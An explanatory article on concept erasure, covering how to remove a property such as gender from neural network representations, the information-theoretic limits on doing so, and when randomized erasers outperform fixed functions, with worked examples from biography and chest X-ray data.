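# Removing one property from a representation, and when that needs randomness

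## What it means to remove a property from a representation

Before a neural network produces an answer, each of its layers turns the input, such as a sentence or an X-ray image, into a long list of numbers. This list is a vector called a *representation* of the input, written X. People often use these vectors on their own. For example, a company can run a language model over its documents once, store the vectors, and train small classifiers on them later. X mixes many properties of the input, and *MANCE* (2026) lists meaning, style and demographic information among them. Concept erasure is the attempt to remove one *property*, A, and leave the rest alone. An *eraser* maps X to a new vector Z, which should hide A.

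The usual test case comes from recruitment. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text. In their made-up example, Nancy Lee graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the correct answer is "nurse". X is the vector a model computes from the biography, and A is the person's gender. The researchers inferred gender largely from pronouns and recorded only two genders, which they acknowledge erases people who fit neither.

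Deleting the first name and words like "she" and "his" from the text leaves other clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted these words and then trained a *probe*, a classifier whose only job is to predict A, on a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so that guessing would be right half the time. A probe that used only the list of words in each biography was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network was right 68.2% of the time. Words such as "husband" and "mother" revealed a good deal about gender, but so much of the vocabulary correlated with gender that deleting all of it was not feasible, which is why researchers edit the vector instead of the text.

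One reason to remove a property is fairness. The word-list classifier, with names and pronouns left in, recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used a linear projection to erase gender from vectors that BERT, an early language model, computed for these biographies. The typical gap between women's and men's recognition rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The trade is a good one, but Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee", because a property can be entangled with content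 the task needs.

Researchers also use erasure to experiment on the model itself. They remove A from X, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes. It is easy to conclude too much from the result. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that a linear probe can fail on an edited representation while the visual cue still affects the decision, because the cue's effect may be encoded nonlinearly or may already have entered later computation.

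Privacy is the most demanding reason to remove a property, because someone may actually want to learn A, and that person chooses the probe. Hospitals increasingly share vectors in place of medical images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies vectors of chest X-rays, shared for detecting a collapsed lung. The same vectors reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. A participating hospital could train a probe on its own patients' records and run it on the vectors from other hospitals.

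### Measuring what a vector reveals

"Reveals" needs a unit. The *entropy* of A is the average uncertainty about it in bits,

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

and H(A|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. The *mutual information* is the difference:

I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X).

Suppose there are eight biographies, four of women and four of men, and X is 1 if a biography mentions patient care and 0 if not. X is 1 for three of the women and one of the men. Without knowing X, the two genders are equally likely, so the entropy of gender, H(A), is 1 bit. When X is 1, the odds are three to one that the subject is a woman, and the entropy is 0.811 bits. When X is 0, the odds are reversed and the entropy is the same. The mutual information is therefore I(A;X) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

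A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property. With two equally common groups, a probe that is right with probability q implies at least 1 − h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a variable with two outcomes of probability q and 1 − q. The 68.2% accuracy on the scrubbed biographies therefore implies that at least about a tenth of a bit of information about gender survived the deletions. A poor probe, however, gives no upper bound. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats probing as estimating mutual information from below, and concludes that one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

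### The task

Hiding A is trivial if nothing else matters: output the same vector for everyone. The difficulty lies in what the eraser keeps. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore poses an optimisation problem, and Simai and colleagues adopt the same target:

maximise I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;A) = 0.

The quantity I(X;Z) is the *retained information*. The constraint is *full erasure*, the independence of Z and A.

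If Z depends on A only through X, and Z is independent of A, then I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|A). The information Z retains about X therefore cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. An eraser cannot always reach this limit. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, give an example in which X has four possible values, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and A has two. The probability of A's first value is 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% for the four values of X, respectively. X has 1.75 bits of entropy and the limit is 1.62 bits, but the best possible eraser, which uses randomness to choose its output, retains only 0.92 bits.

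In real data such as the biographies, erasing gender also removes some information about occupation. Few surgeons are women, so a vector that encodes "surgeon" also carries information about gender. No eraser can remove all information about gender from Z and still let every occupation be recovered exactly. Simai and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption, which they call idealised, that everything worth keeping is independent of A.

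Another drawback of the measure is that retained information can be infinite when X varies continuously. Rassouli and Gündüz construct a case in which, for any whole number M, some eraser hides A completely and still retains log₂ M bits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids this problem by assuming that X takes finitely many values, and justifies the assumption with examples such as the finite number of words in English.

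### How strong a claim of erasure is

Papers mean different things when they report that a property has been removed. The weakest claim is that a fixed probe, trained earlier on X, fails on Z. Shuffling the order of the coordinates can cause this failure, because the probe's weights are then applied to the wrong coordinates. But a new probe trained on the shuffled vectors does as well as the old one did on X. He et al. assume an attacker who knows A for some of the released vectors, which is enough to train a new probe.

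A stricter standard is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe, even a newly trained one, predicts A better than a constant guess. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. "Better" means lower expected loss under any convex loss, the kind of penalty such probes minimise in training. Belrose and colleagues proved that the condition holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

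Equal means can leave a lot behind. Let Z be a single number, 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, with equal chances, for every woman. Both means are zero, so the best linear probe returns the same answer for everybody. Anyone who squares the number reads off gender without a single error. (Even a cut-off set by hand at 0.5 would classify three quarters of a balanced group correctly; the guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy.)

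Full erasure means that no probe can recover the property from the representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes protection against all adversaries as the field's goal and notes that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear ones. *MUtE* (2026) calls general nonlinear erasure an open challenge.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) puts these standards on one scale by measuring how much the best probe in a chosen family can reduce uncertainty about A. This reduction equals ordinary mutual information when the family contains every possible probe, but it can be zero for linear probes even when the mutual information is large. In the paper's example, an intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in full, but it is encrypted, and a reader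 without the computing power to decrypt it learns nothing. A guarantee against one family of probes also holds for any smaller family inside it, but not necessarily for a larger one.

### Why rotating a vector hides nothing

Suppose an eraser takes X, perhaps makes some random draws that have nothing to do with A, and returns Z. For someone who already has X, Z adds nothing about A, so I(A;Z|X) = 0. The information that X and Z jointly hold about A splits in two ways:

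I(A;X) + I(A;Z|X) = I(A;Z) + I(A;X|Z).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence

I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X).

This is the *data-processing inequality*: no amount of processing adds information about A.

If the map is one-to-one, X can be computed from Z. The inequality then also applies with Z as the input and X as the output, which gives I(A;X) ≤ I(A;Z), so the two quantities are equal. Rotating a vector, multiplying it by a non-zero number, shifting it or shuffling its coordinates therefore removes no information about gender, even though a probe trained on the original vectors may fail on the new ones. To remove any information, an eraser has to send different vectors to the same output or use randomness to make them harder to tell apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) chooses projections partly because they cannot be inverted.

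For the same reason, a large model can't be expected to lose the unwanted property on its own. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that transformer language models map different texts to different sequences of hidden vectors. They found no two texts with the same vectors in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the vectors. The full sequence of vectors for Nancy Lee's biography therefore holds exactly as much information about her gender as the biography does.

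Processing can change how easily a weak probe extracts information. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information but makes the message readable, which raises Xu and colleagues' measure. A later computation can therefore expose to a linear probe a property that an earlier computation had hidden from it. Only full erasure prevents this, because once I(Z;A) is zero, the data processing inequality implies that it stays zero.

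### Whether the eraser receives the label

The proof assumed that Z depends on A only through X, but some erasers break that assumption. Fitting nearly any eraser requires examples with known values of A. *Label access* refers to whether the fitted eraser also receives the true value of A when it is applied to a new vector X, or receives only X.

This changes what is possible. Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms*, showed that adding the sensitive data to the eraser's input never worsens the best available trade-off and can strictly improve it. Rassouli and Gündüz supply the starkest case. Let X be a single number and A a numerical property such as age, and let the two be correlated and jointly Gaussian (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them). Working from X alone, an eraser can achieve independence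 from A only by retaining nothing whatever. With A in hand it can subtract the part of X that A predicts:

Z = X − (Cov(X,A) / Var(A)) · (A − E[A]).

For Gaussian variables, this Z is independent of A. When the correlation between X and A is 0.5, Z retains one bit of information about X, while the output of an eraser without access to the label retains none.

An appendix to *LEACE* derives the same subtraction for vectors and shows that it is the smallest edit that removes all covariance with A. When A is gender, the formula shifts the women's vectors and the men's vectors so that both groups have the same mean. This ensures linear guardedness, but if the data are not Gaussian, nonlinear predictors may still recover information about A.

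An eraser that uses the label A needs to be given the gender behind every new biography, even when the biography's author never stated it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives its erasers only X, so that they work where A is missing. When an eraser also receives A, the data-processing inequality no longer guarantees that its output Z reveals no more about A than X does, because a badly designed eraser can write A into Z. Results from erasers with and without the label are therefore not directly comparable.

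### Ways to build an eraser

Projection methods, of which LEACE is the best known, remove the directions of X along which the groups differ. Other methods train a neural network to produce Z, using either an adversary that tries to predict A from Z or a penalty on the dependence between Z and A. The remaining methods use randomness. They either draw Z from a distribution designed to hide A or add noise, as in differential privacy, which guarantees that any two inputs give each output with nearly the same probability.

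## When a fixed function must fail and a random one works

For some data, no useful fixed function can fully erase a property, but a random one can. Suppose half the biographies in a set are of women and half are of men. A woman's vector is x1 or x2, each with probability 1/2. A man's vector is x3 with probability 1/3 or x4 with probability 2/3. Anyone who sees the vector knows the gender.

A *deterministic eraser* is a fixed function, so it always gives the same output for the same vector. Here it can only sort the four vectors into cells and output the cell. The output hides gender only if each cell is as probable for women as for men. A woman's vector lands in a given cell with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the cell contains neither, one or both of x1 and x2. For men, the possible probabilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two lists share only 0 and 1, so all four vectors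 must go into the same cell. The output is then the same for everybody, and the eraser retains 0 bits.

A *randomized eraser* draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on the input, so it can split a vector between cells. The last three columns of this table give the probability of each output:

| Vector | Gender | Probability within gender | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
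| x1 | women | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x2 | women | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | men | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | men | 2/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

For women, cell 1 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, cell 2 has 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and cell 3 has 1/2. For men, the probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The two distributions match, so this is full erasure.

The cell still contains a good deal of information about the vector. Across the whole population, the four vectors have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 1.959 bits of entropy. Each cell leaves two equally likely candidates, one woman's vector and one man's, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The eraser therefore retains 1.959 − 1 = 0.959 bits.

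The fractions in the table come from the following construction. Each gender has a strip of length 1, divided into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of that gender's vectors. The women's strip has a boundary at 1/2 and the men's has one at 1/3. Cutting both strips at both places produces three cells of lengths 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. To erase a vector, the eraser picks a random point in that vector's segment and outputs the cell that contains the point. Over many biographies, the points spread evenly along both strips. The construction works for any finite number of vectors and groups, provided that each vector belongs to only one group, because the vector has to determine which strip the eraser uses.

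### The upper bound

No full eraser that sees only X could retain more, because the three cells reach the limit H(X|A) from the previous section. To prove the limit, split the information that Z holds about X and A together in two ways:

I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X).

Full erasure makes the first term zero. The last term is zero because the eraser works from X alone. What remains is

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A).

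In the example, the uncertainty about the vector is 1 bit for a woman and 0.918 bits for a man, so H(X|A), the average, is 0.959 bits. An eraser reaches the bound when H(X|Z,A) is zero, so that someone who knew both the output and the gender could identify the vector. The table meets this condition because each cell contains one vector per gender.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves the same bound but also claims that it cannot be reached unless the groups have the same list of probabilities in some order. The four vectors are a counterexample. The paper's argument treats Z as a function of X, so it covers only deterministic erasers, even though the paper's own method for unequal groups uses random draws. For deterministic erasers the claim is right, and when the lists match, a fixed function can reach the bound. If x3 and x4 also had probability 1/2 each, for example,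 a fixed function could pair x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 and retain a full bit.

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) describes an even easier case. Let X consist of two parts, A and a W that is independent of A. The eraser deletes A and outputs W, which carries exactly H(X|A) bits. Most people probably picture this case when they talk about removing a property, but few representations split this neatly.

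### A test for each kind of eraser

A deterministic eraser can retain some information about X exactly when X's values have a subset S, neither empty nor the whole set, within which A has the same distribution as in the whole population. If such a subset exists, A also has that distribution outside S, so the eraser can output whether X is in S without revealing anything about A. Conversely, if an eraser retains something and its output is independent of A, the values of X that it sends to any one output form such a subset.

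It helps to write this as a sum. For each value x and each value a of the property, define the surplus

d(x,a) = p(x) · (P(a|x) − P(a)).

For every a, the surpluses of all the values of X add up to zero. The subset test requires a smaller collection of these values whose surpluses also add up to zero.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n vectors into two non-empty sets, and each requires its own exact equality. That gives seven possible divisions for four vectors and more than 500 million for thirty, but a slight change to a single probability is generally enough to break an equality that holds. If the probabilities come from any continuous distribution, the chance that even one of these finitely many equalities holds is zero. The condition is even harder to meet for a property with more than two values, because several sums must be zero at once.

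Exact matches do occur when the data have some regularity behind them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that if every vector in every group is equally probable, any one-to-one matching between the groups will do. Word frequencies have no such regularity. (A continuous distribution escapes the problem altogether, since it can supply a set of any probability one likes.)

A randomized eraser with two outputs has more freedom. Let c(x) be the probability that it outputs 1 when it receives x. The output is independent of A when

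Σ c(x) · d(x,a) = 0 for every a,

where the sum runs over the values of X. For a deterministic eraser each c(x) has to be 0 or 1, which gives back the subset test. A randomized one may use any number in between, and an equation that almost never has a useful solution in zeros and ones often has plenty in fractions.

Rassouli and Gündüz state the resulting test in terms of a matrix with one column for each value x of X. Each column lists the probabilities P(a|x) for every value a of the property A. A randomized eraser can hide A and still retain something exactly when these columns are linearly dependent, meaning that there are numbers v(x), not all zero, with Σ P(a|x)·v(x) = 0 for every a. Such a v is in the null space of the matrix.

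Calmon and colleagues show how to turn v into an eraser. Set f(x) = v(x)/p(x). The average of f(X) is then zero within every group. Toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability

P(heads|x) = 1/2 + ε·f(x),

with ε small enough to keep all these probabilities between 0 and 1. Within each group the biases cancel, so heads has probability exactly 1/2 whatever the value of A. But the bias differs from one value of X to another, so the coin carries some information about X.

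Each column has one entry for each value of A, so the columns are always linearly dependent when there are more columns than values of A. A randomized eraser can therefore always retain something if X has more values than A. For a property with two values, three distinct vectors are enough.

The coin shows that erasure is possible, but it is rarely the best eraser. On the four vectors, the best such coin always comes up heads for x1 and x3, always tails for x2, and heads a quarter of the time for x4. It retains 0.730 bits, while the three cells retain 0.959. Calmon and colleagues warn that the amount of information their construction guarantees can be far too low, especially when X has many values.

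The difference between the two tests matters when choosing an algorithm. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) posed the problem of minimising I(Z;A) while keeping I(X;Z) above a chosen level. Their definition allows Z to be drawn at random, but their algorithm always produces a fixed function. It starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges the pair of outputs whose merger reduces the leakage most. On the four vectors, it can bring the leakage to zero only by merging all four into one output.

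### When each value is only weak evidence

In the opening example the vector gave the gender away. More often a vector just shifts the odds. The four-valued example from Rassouli and Gündüz in the previous section is of this kind. Overall, A takes its first value with probability 46.25%, and each value of X raises or lowers that figure:

| Value | Probability | Chance of A's first value | Surplus, in 640ths | Output of the best eraser |
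|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 30% | −52 | cell 1 (94.2%) or cell 2 (5.8%) |
| x2 | 1/4 | 80% | +54 | cell 1 (90.7%) or cell 3 (9.3%) |
| x3 | 1/8 | 50% | +3 | cell 2 |
| x4 | 1/8 | 40% | −5 | cell 3 |

A deterministic eraser can retain nothing here, because no division of the four values into two groups gives each group a total surplus of zero. There are seven possible divisions, and checking one side of each is enough because the other side has the opposite sum. Four divisions separate a single value from the rest, and no single value has a surplus of zero. The other three pair x1 with another value, giving a total surplus of +2 with x2, −49 with x3, and −57 with x4.

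The best randomized eraser is the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Rassouli and Gündüz describe the eraser backwards. Each output z comes with a distribution over the values of X that could have produced it. Two conditions apply:

- Under each of these distributions, A's first value must have its overall probability, 46.25%.
- Weighted by how often each output occurs, the distributions must average to the original distribution of X.

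The aim is to leave as little uncertainty about X as possible. Entropy is concave, so the search needs to consider only the extreme distributions, those that are not mixtures of other permitted distributions. In this example, each involves just two values of X. The pair x1 and x4 cannot reach 46.25% because both percentages are too low, and x2 and x3 cannot because both are too high. Each of the other four pairs works in exactly one proportion. For instance, 67.5% of x1 and 32.5% of x2 gives 46.25%. The last step is to choose how often to use each pair, and both the average uncertainty and the constraints are linear in those weights.

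The best weights are 0.698 for the pair x1 and x2, 0.154 for x1 and x3, and 0.148 for x2 and x4. They leave 0.835 bits of uncertainty, which accounts for the 0.92 bits given in the previous section. (The paper prints 0.906, which does not agree with its own weights.)

Another result in the same paper helps explain why the best eraser falls so far short of H(X|A) here. If two values of X have identical columns, they give the same evidence about A, so an eraser can safely preserve the distinction between them. Let T be the variable that merges all values with identical columns. The best eraser retains at least H(X) − H(T). In the opening example, x1 and x2 have identical columns, as do x3 and x4, so T is gender and this lower bound equals the upper bound of 0.959 bits. In the present example, all four columns differ, so the lower bound is zero and all the information the eraser retains comes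 from mixing values that shift the odds in opposite directions.

The same method works for other measures of what survives. If the eraser must output a guess at X, always guessing x1 is right half the time, while the best eraser is right 72% of the time. Neither reveals anything about the property being removed. If the values are the numbers 1 to 4 and the aim is to minimize squared error, the best eraser reduces the error from 1.109 to 0.241. It uses a different set of pairs, so no single eraser is best for all purposes.

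Setting up the program requires the exact joint distribution of X and A, and the program's size grows quickly. If X has n values and A has k, there can be as many candidate extreme distributions as there are ways to choose k items from n. For 1,000 vectors and a property with five values, that is about 8 trillion.

Exactness matters little in this example. A fixed function that reports only whether X is in the pair x1 and x2 misses the subset test by 2/640. It retains 0.811 bits and leaks about 0.00015 bits. A's second value is more likely for either output, so no probe could use the output to beat a constant guess on accuracy. Makhdoumi and colleagues also bound how much the leak can help other attackers. If an attacker's loss function never exceeds L in absolute value, the leak can improve the attacker's expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(Z;A), with the information measured in nats.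 Here the bound is about 3% of L.

Keeping the leak small is harder in the opening example. Pairing x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 leaks 0.021 bits, and a probe can then guess the gender correctly 58% of the time. With many vectors, many deterministic erasers leak very little, so one will often be good enough if a small leak is acceptable, but guaranteeing zero leakage requires randomness.

### Random decisions in a fair classifier

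Randomness helps with decisions for the same reason. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) consider a classifier that must satisfy demographic parity, which means accepting the same share of each group. An example is selecting applicants from two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group has the same profile on paper, and three quarters of them are qualified. Half of the second group have that same profile, and half of those are qualified. The rest have a different profile, and none of them are qualified.

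The classifier takes both the profile and the group as input. A deterministic classifier must treat everyone in the first group alike, so it accepts either all of them or none. Parity then requires it to make the same decision for everyone in the second group. Whether it accepts or rejects everyone, it is wrong for half of the applicants.

A randomized classifier can accept each member of the first group with probability 1/2. In the second group, it accepts everyone with the shared profile and rejects the others. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 1/2. Random acceptance is wrong half the time in the first group, which adds 1/4 to the overall error, and accepting unqualified people from the second group adds another 1/8. The total error is 3/8, compared with a minimum of 1/4 without the parity requirement. In this example, parity therefore adds 1/8 to the error with a randomized classifier,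 half the 1/4 it adds with a fixed one.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity ranks the profiles in each group by the chance that a person is qualified, and accepts the same top fraction of both groups. It needs a random draw for at most one profile per group, the one that straddles the cut-off. They also construct randomized representations on which every classifier satisfies parity and the best one is as accurate as the best fair classifier on the original data. These results assume that the group is known at the time of the decision, which is a form of label access.

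The practical objection to a random function is that it may give the same person a different decision the second time, as Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge. A rejected applicant probably wouldn't be satisfied with a decision made at random.

Repetition is also a problem for erasers, because repeated draws can reveal the erased property. If someone runs the same biography through the three-cell eraser twice and gets cells 1 and 2, the subject must be a woman, because only x1 can produce both. Getting cells 2 and 3 would likewise identify x4, a man. The guarantee covers only a single draw, so an operator should draw once for each vector, store the result, and release that stored value every time.

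### Where neither kind works

When the columns of P(A|X) are linearly independent, randomness cannot help. Zamani, Zarrabian and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy Mechanism Design Under a Bounded α-Lift Leakage Constraint with χ²-Utility*, give an identity that makes the reason plain. They assume that X and A have equally many values and that the matrix, M for short, is invertible. Then for every output z,

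P(X|z) − P(X) = M⁻¹ · (P(A|z) − P(A)).

Full erasure makes the bracket on the right zero, so the left side is zero too and the output contains no information about X.

The smallest case is a representation X with only two values. If A depends on X at all, the two columns of probabilities differ and are therefore linearly independent, so the only full eraser is a constant. The same is true when X is a function of A, for example when A is a person's exact age and X records only the decade. Calmon and colleagues show that every bit of information an eraser keeps about such an X is also information about A.

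When the columns are independent, some information can still be kept if a small leak is acceptable. Calmon and colleagues measure how close the columns are to being dependent. They consider every numerical feature f(X) with mean 0 and variance 1, and score how well A predicts it by the average square of E[f(X)|A]. When X has no more values than A, the lowest score is the smallest *principal inertia component*. If this component is zero, there is a feature that A does not predict at all, and the biased coin can reveal it safely. If it is positive, removing all information about A also removes all information about X, but the lowest achievable ratio of leaked to retained information is no larger than the component.

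The ratio improves when an eraser can process several independent records together, because the smallest component for n records is the nth power of the component for one. Suppose X and A are fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time. The component is 0.64 for one record and about 0.012 for ten. If an eraser releases only whether the number of heads among ten X's is odd or even, it retains 1 bit and leaks about 0.008 bits about all ten A's together. But that output reveals little about any single record, so it is of limited use to someone who wants the individual vectors.

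Zamani and colleagues study a single record and limit what each output may reveal about A. They measure how much the output retains about X by the squared relative change in the probabilities of X's values. When the limit, ε, is small, the most an eraser can retain grows in proportion to ε.

Calmon and colleagues caution that counting values works only when there are finitely many. The previous section's Gaussian example, in which X and A are two correlated numbers, shows why. X has infinitely many values, but so does A, and Rassouli and Gündüz prove that the columns behave as if they were independent. Given X = x, A follows a bell curve whose centre moves in proportion to x. So the distribution of A given an output z is the distribution of X given z, rescaled and blurred by a bell curve. Full erasure requires these blurred distributions to be the same for every output.

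A Gaussian blur is reversible in principle, because it shrinks each wave in a distribution's Fourier transform by a known factor that is never zero. Two distributions that are identical after the blur must therefore have been identical before it. The distribution of X is then the same for every output, so Z is independent of X.

This impossibility depends on both variables being single numbers. If A has only two values, recording whether the person is over 40, an eraser can hide it and still retain a great deal of the information in X. If X is a vector whose coordinates are jointly Gaussian with A, some combination of the coordinates is uncorrelated with A. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so a fixed function can output that combination and reveal nothing about age.

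## When a fixed function is enough

A randomized eraser is awkward to run because sampling it twice for the same biography can reveal the gender. A fixed function avoids this problem because it always returns the same output for the same input. Whether it can hide the property completely depends on how the groups are distributed, whether the eraser receives the label, and whether the data are continuous.

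### Groups that match

When each vector belongs to one group and the groups' lists of probabilities match, a fixed function can reach the limit H(X|A) by pairing vectors of equal probability, as in the previous section. If several vectors are equally probable, the choice of pairs determines which information the output keeps. Suppose a biography is equally likely to describe a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse or a male surgeon, and each of the four has its own vector. An eraser that merges the two nurses and merges the two surgeons outputs the occupation. Another could merge the female nurse with the male surgeon and the female surgeon with the male nurse. It also hides gender and retains one bit, but its output reveals nothing about occupation.

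Groups can match even when they overlap. Let X be a single number that follows N(−1,1) for women and N(1,1) for men, meaning bell curves with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. In a balanced population, guessing gender from the sign of X is right 84% of the time. Now let Z = |X|, which folds the number line at zero. If φ is the density of N(0,1), the density of Z at a positive number z is

- φ(z+1) + φ(z−1) for women, from x = z and x = −z,
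- φ(z−1) + φ(z+1) for men.

The sums are equal, so Z is independent of gender. A linear function of X is independent of gender only if it is constant, because any non-zero multiple of X has a different mean in each group.

The fold discards more information than it has to. If the groups are equally large, x and −x are equally likely for any given |x|, so the fold loses exactly one bit about X, although X contained only 0.49 bits about gender. In higher dimensions, that is a small loss. Whenever two Gaussian groups have the same covariance, we can rescale the space so that both are round, then merge each point with its mirror image across the plane halfway between the means. This loses at most one bit, however many coordinates X has.

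Unequal variances break the symmetry. If the men follow N(1,4) instead, |X| is below 2 for 84% of women but only 62% of men, and a probe that uses this cut-off is right 61% of the time. Moving the fold or stretching one side does not help, because the map that pairs the two sides has to carry each group's distribution onto the other's. The map x → −2x − 1 carries the women's distribution onto the men's, but it carries the men's onto N(−3,16), not the women's distribution.

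### An independent remainder

Simai and colleagues start from an assumption about where the data come from. They suppose that X = f(W,A), where W is a hidden remainder independent of A, and f never gives the same vector for two different pairs of W and A. Their theorem concerns a fixed eraser Z = e(X). If Z is independent of A, and some decoder can reconstruct X exactly from Z and A, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|A) = H(W).

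The first equality holds because exact reconstruction meets the previous section's condition for reaching the limit. The second holds because f is a one-to-one relabelling of W within each group, and W is independent of A. So the eraser keeps everything except the property.

For finitely many vectors, the assumption is equivalent to the matching condition. If the assumption holds, the probability of f(w,a) within group a is the probability of w, so every group has the same list of probabilities. Conversely, if the lists match, W can be the position in the common list. The four vectors at the start of the previous section fail the condition, and a fixed function could retain nothing from them.

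For continuous data, the assumption is much weaker than it looks. A one-to-one map can take any continuous distribution to any other, apart from sets of probability zero. So if X determines A and has a continuous distribution within each group, some W always exists. The harder requirement is that a network can learn W and a user would want to keep it.

The two overlapping bell curves fall outside the theorem for a different reason, which is that X does not determine A. Folding x to |x| hides gender completely, but no decoder can recover x, because its sign is still uncertain given |x| and the gender.

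Simai and colleagues also simulated a remainder that depends on the property. W had three independent Gaussian coordinates. The property was the quartile of a score that mixed the first coordinate with noise, in a proportion that the researchers varied from none to all. At every setting, a probe trained on the erased vectors stayed near 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. The other two coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually harder to recover as its link to the property grew. These results are encouraging, but the simulation limits the dependence to one of three coordinates, whereas gender in the biographies is entangled with occupation and much of the vocabulary.

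Reconstruction is never exact in practice. Suppose the average squared error is ε, and W can be computed from X and A by a map that stretches distances by a factor of at most L. Then W can be estimated from Z and A with an average squared error of at most L²ε. This bound holds whether or not Z hides A, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that A has been erased.

### Ranks within a group

An eraser that receives the label has an easier task. If X is a single continuous number, the eraser can replace it with its rank within its own group:

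Z = F_A(X),

where F_a(x) is the share of group a with a value of at most x. In the example with equal variances, a woman with X = 0 gets rank 0.84 and a man with X = 0 gets 0.16. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, whatever the shape of the original distribution, so Z is independent of A. Unequal variances do no harm. Anyone who knows the label can convert the rank back into X.

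Ranking each coordinate of a vector separately is not enough. If two coordinates rise together among women but move in opposite directions among men, each rank has the same distribution in both groups, but the pair still reveals gender. The eraser can instead rank the first coordinate within the group, then the second among members of the group with the same first coordinate, and so on. This requires estimating each coordinate's distribution given the group and all earlier coordinates, which is hard with hundreds of coordinates.

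Agarwal and Deshpande classify mapping every group to a common distribution as one of the methods that Feldman and colleagues named "total repair". Many of these methods rely on a continuous feature space because it rules out ties. Ties occur at an *atom*, a single value that has positive probability. Suppose X is years of experience, and 40% of women and 10% of men have the lowest value, zero. If everyone with zero gets the same rank within their gender, that rank is 0.4 for women and 0.1 for men, which reveals their gender. The eraser therefore has to break ties at random, drawing a number between 0 and 0.4 for each of these women and between 0 and 0.1 for each of these men. This is the strip construction from the previous section, except that the label now determines the strip.

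Ranking with random tie-breaking proves the *functional representation lemma*, a general result that for any A and X there is a Z, independent of A, such that X is a function of A and Z. An eraser with access to the label can therefore always hide the property completely and still let anyone who knows the label recover X exactly.

The lemma does not promise that Z alone carries much about X. For any such Z,

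I(X;Z) = H(X|A) − I(A;Z|X).

The last term measures how much the eraser relied on the label beyond what X revealed. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, proved that some Z keeps this term to at most log₂(I(A;X) + 1) + 4 bits. For a property with two values, the bound adds nothing because the term can never exceed one bit. It helps when the property has many values. Suppose a text has a million equally likely possible authors and X reveals 5 bits about which one wrote it. The term could then be as large as 14.9 bits, but the bound guarantees that some Z keeps it to at most 6.6.

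The construction gives each possible vector x a random waiting time, drawn independently of A. For group a, it divides each time by the probability of x in that group and selects the vector with the smallest result. The selected vector has exactly the distribution of group a. Given the actual vector and group, the eraser draws a set of times under which that vector is selected for that group, and outputs the times. Because all groups share the same times, a vector with a very short time tends to be selected in several groups, so the output narrows down X even for someone who does not know A.

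For a property with two values, Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, found the exact optimum. Let r be the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of vectors. The most that Z can retain is

H(X) − r·H(A).

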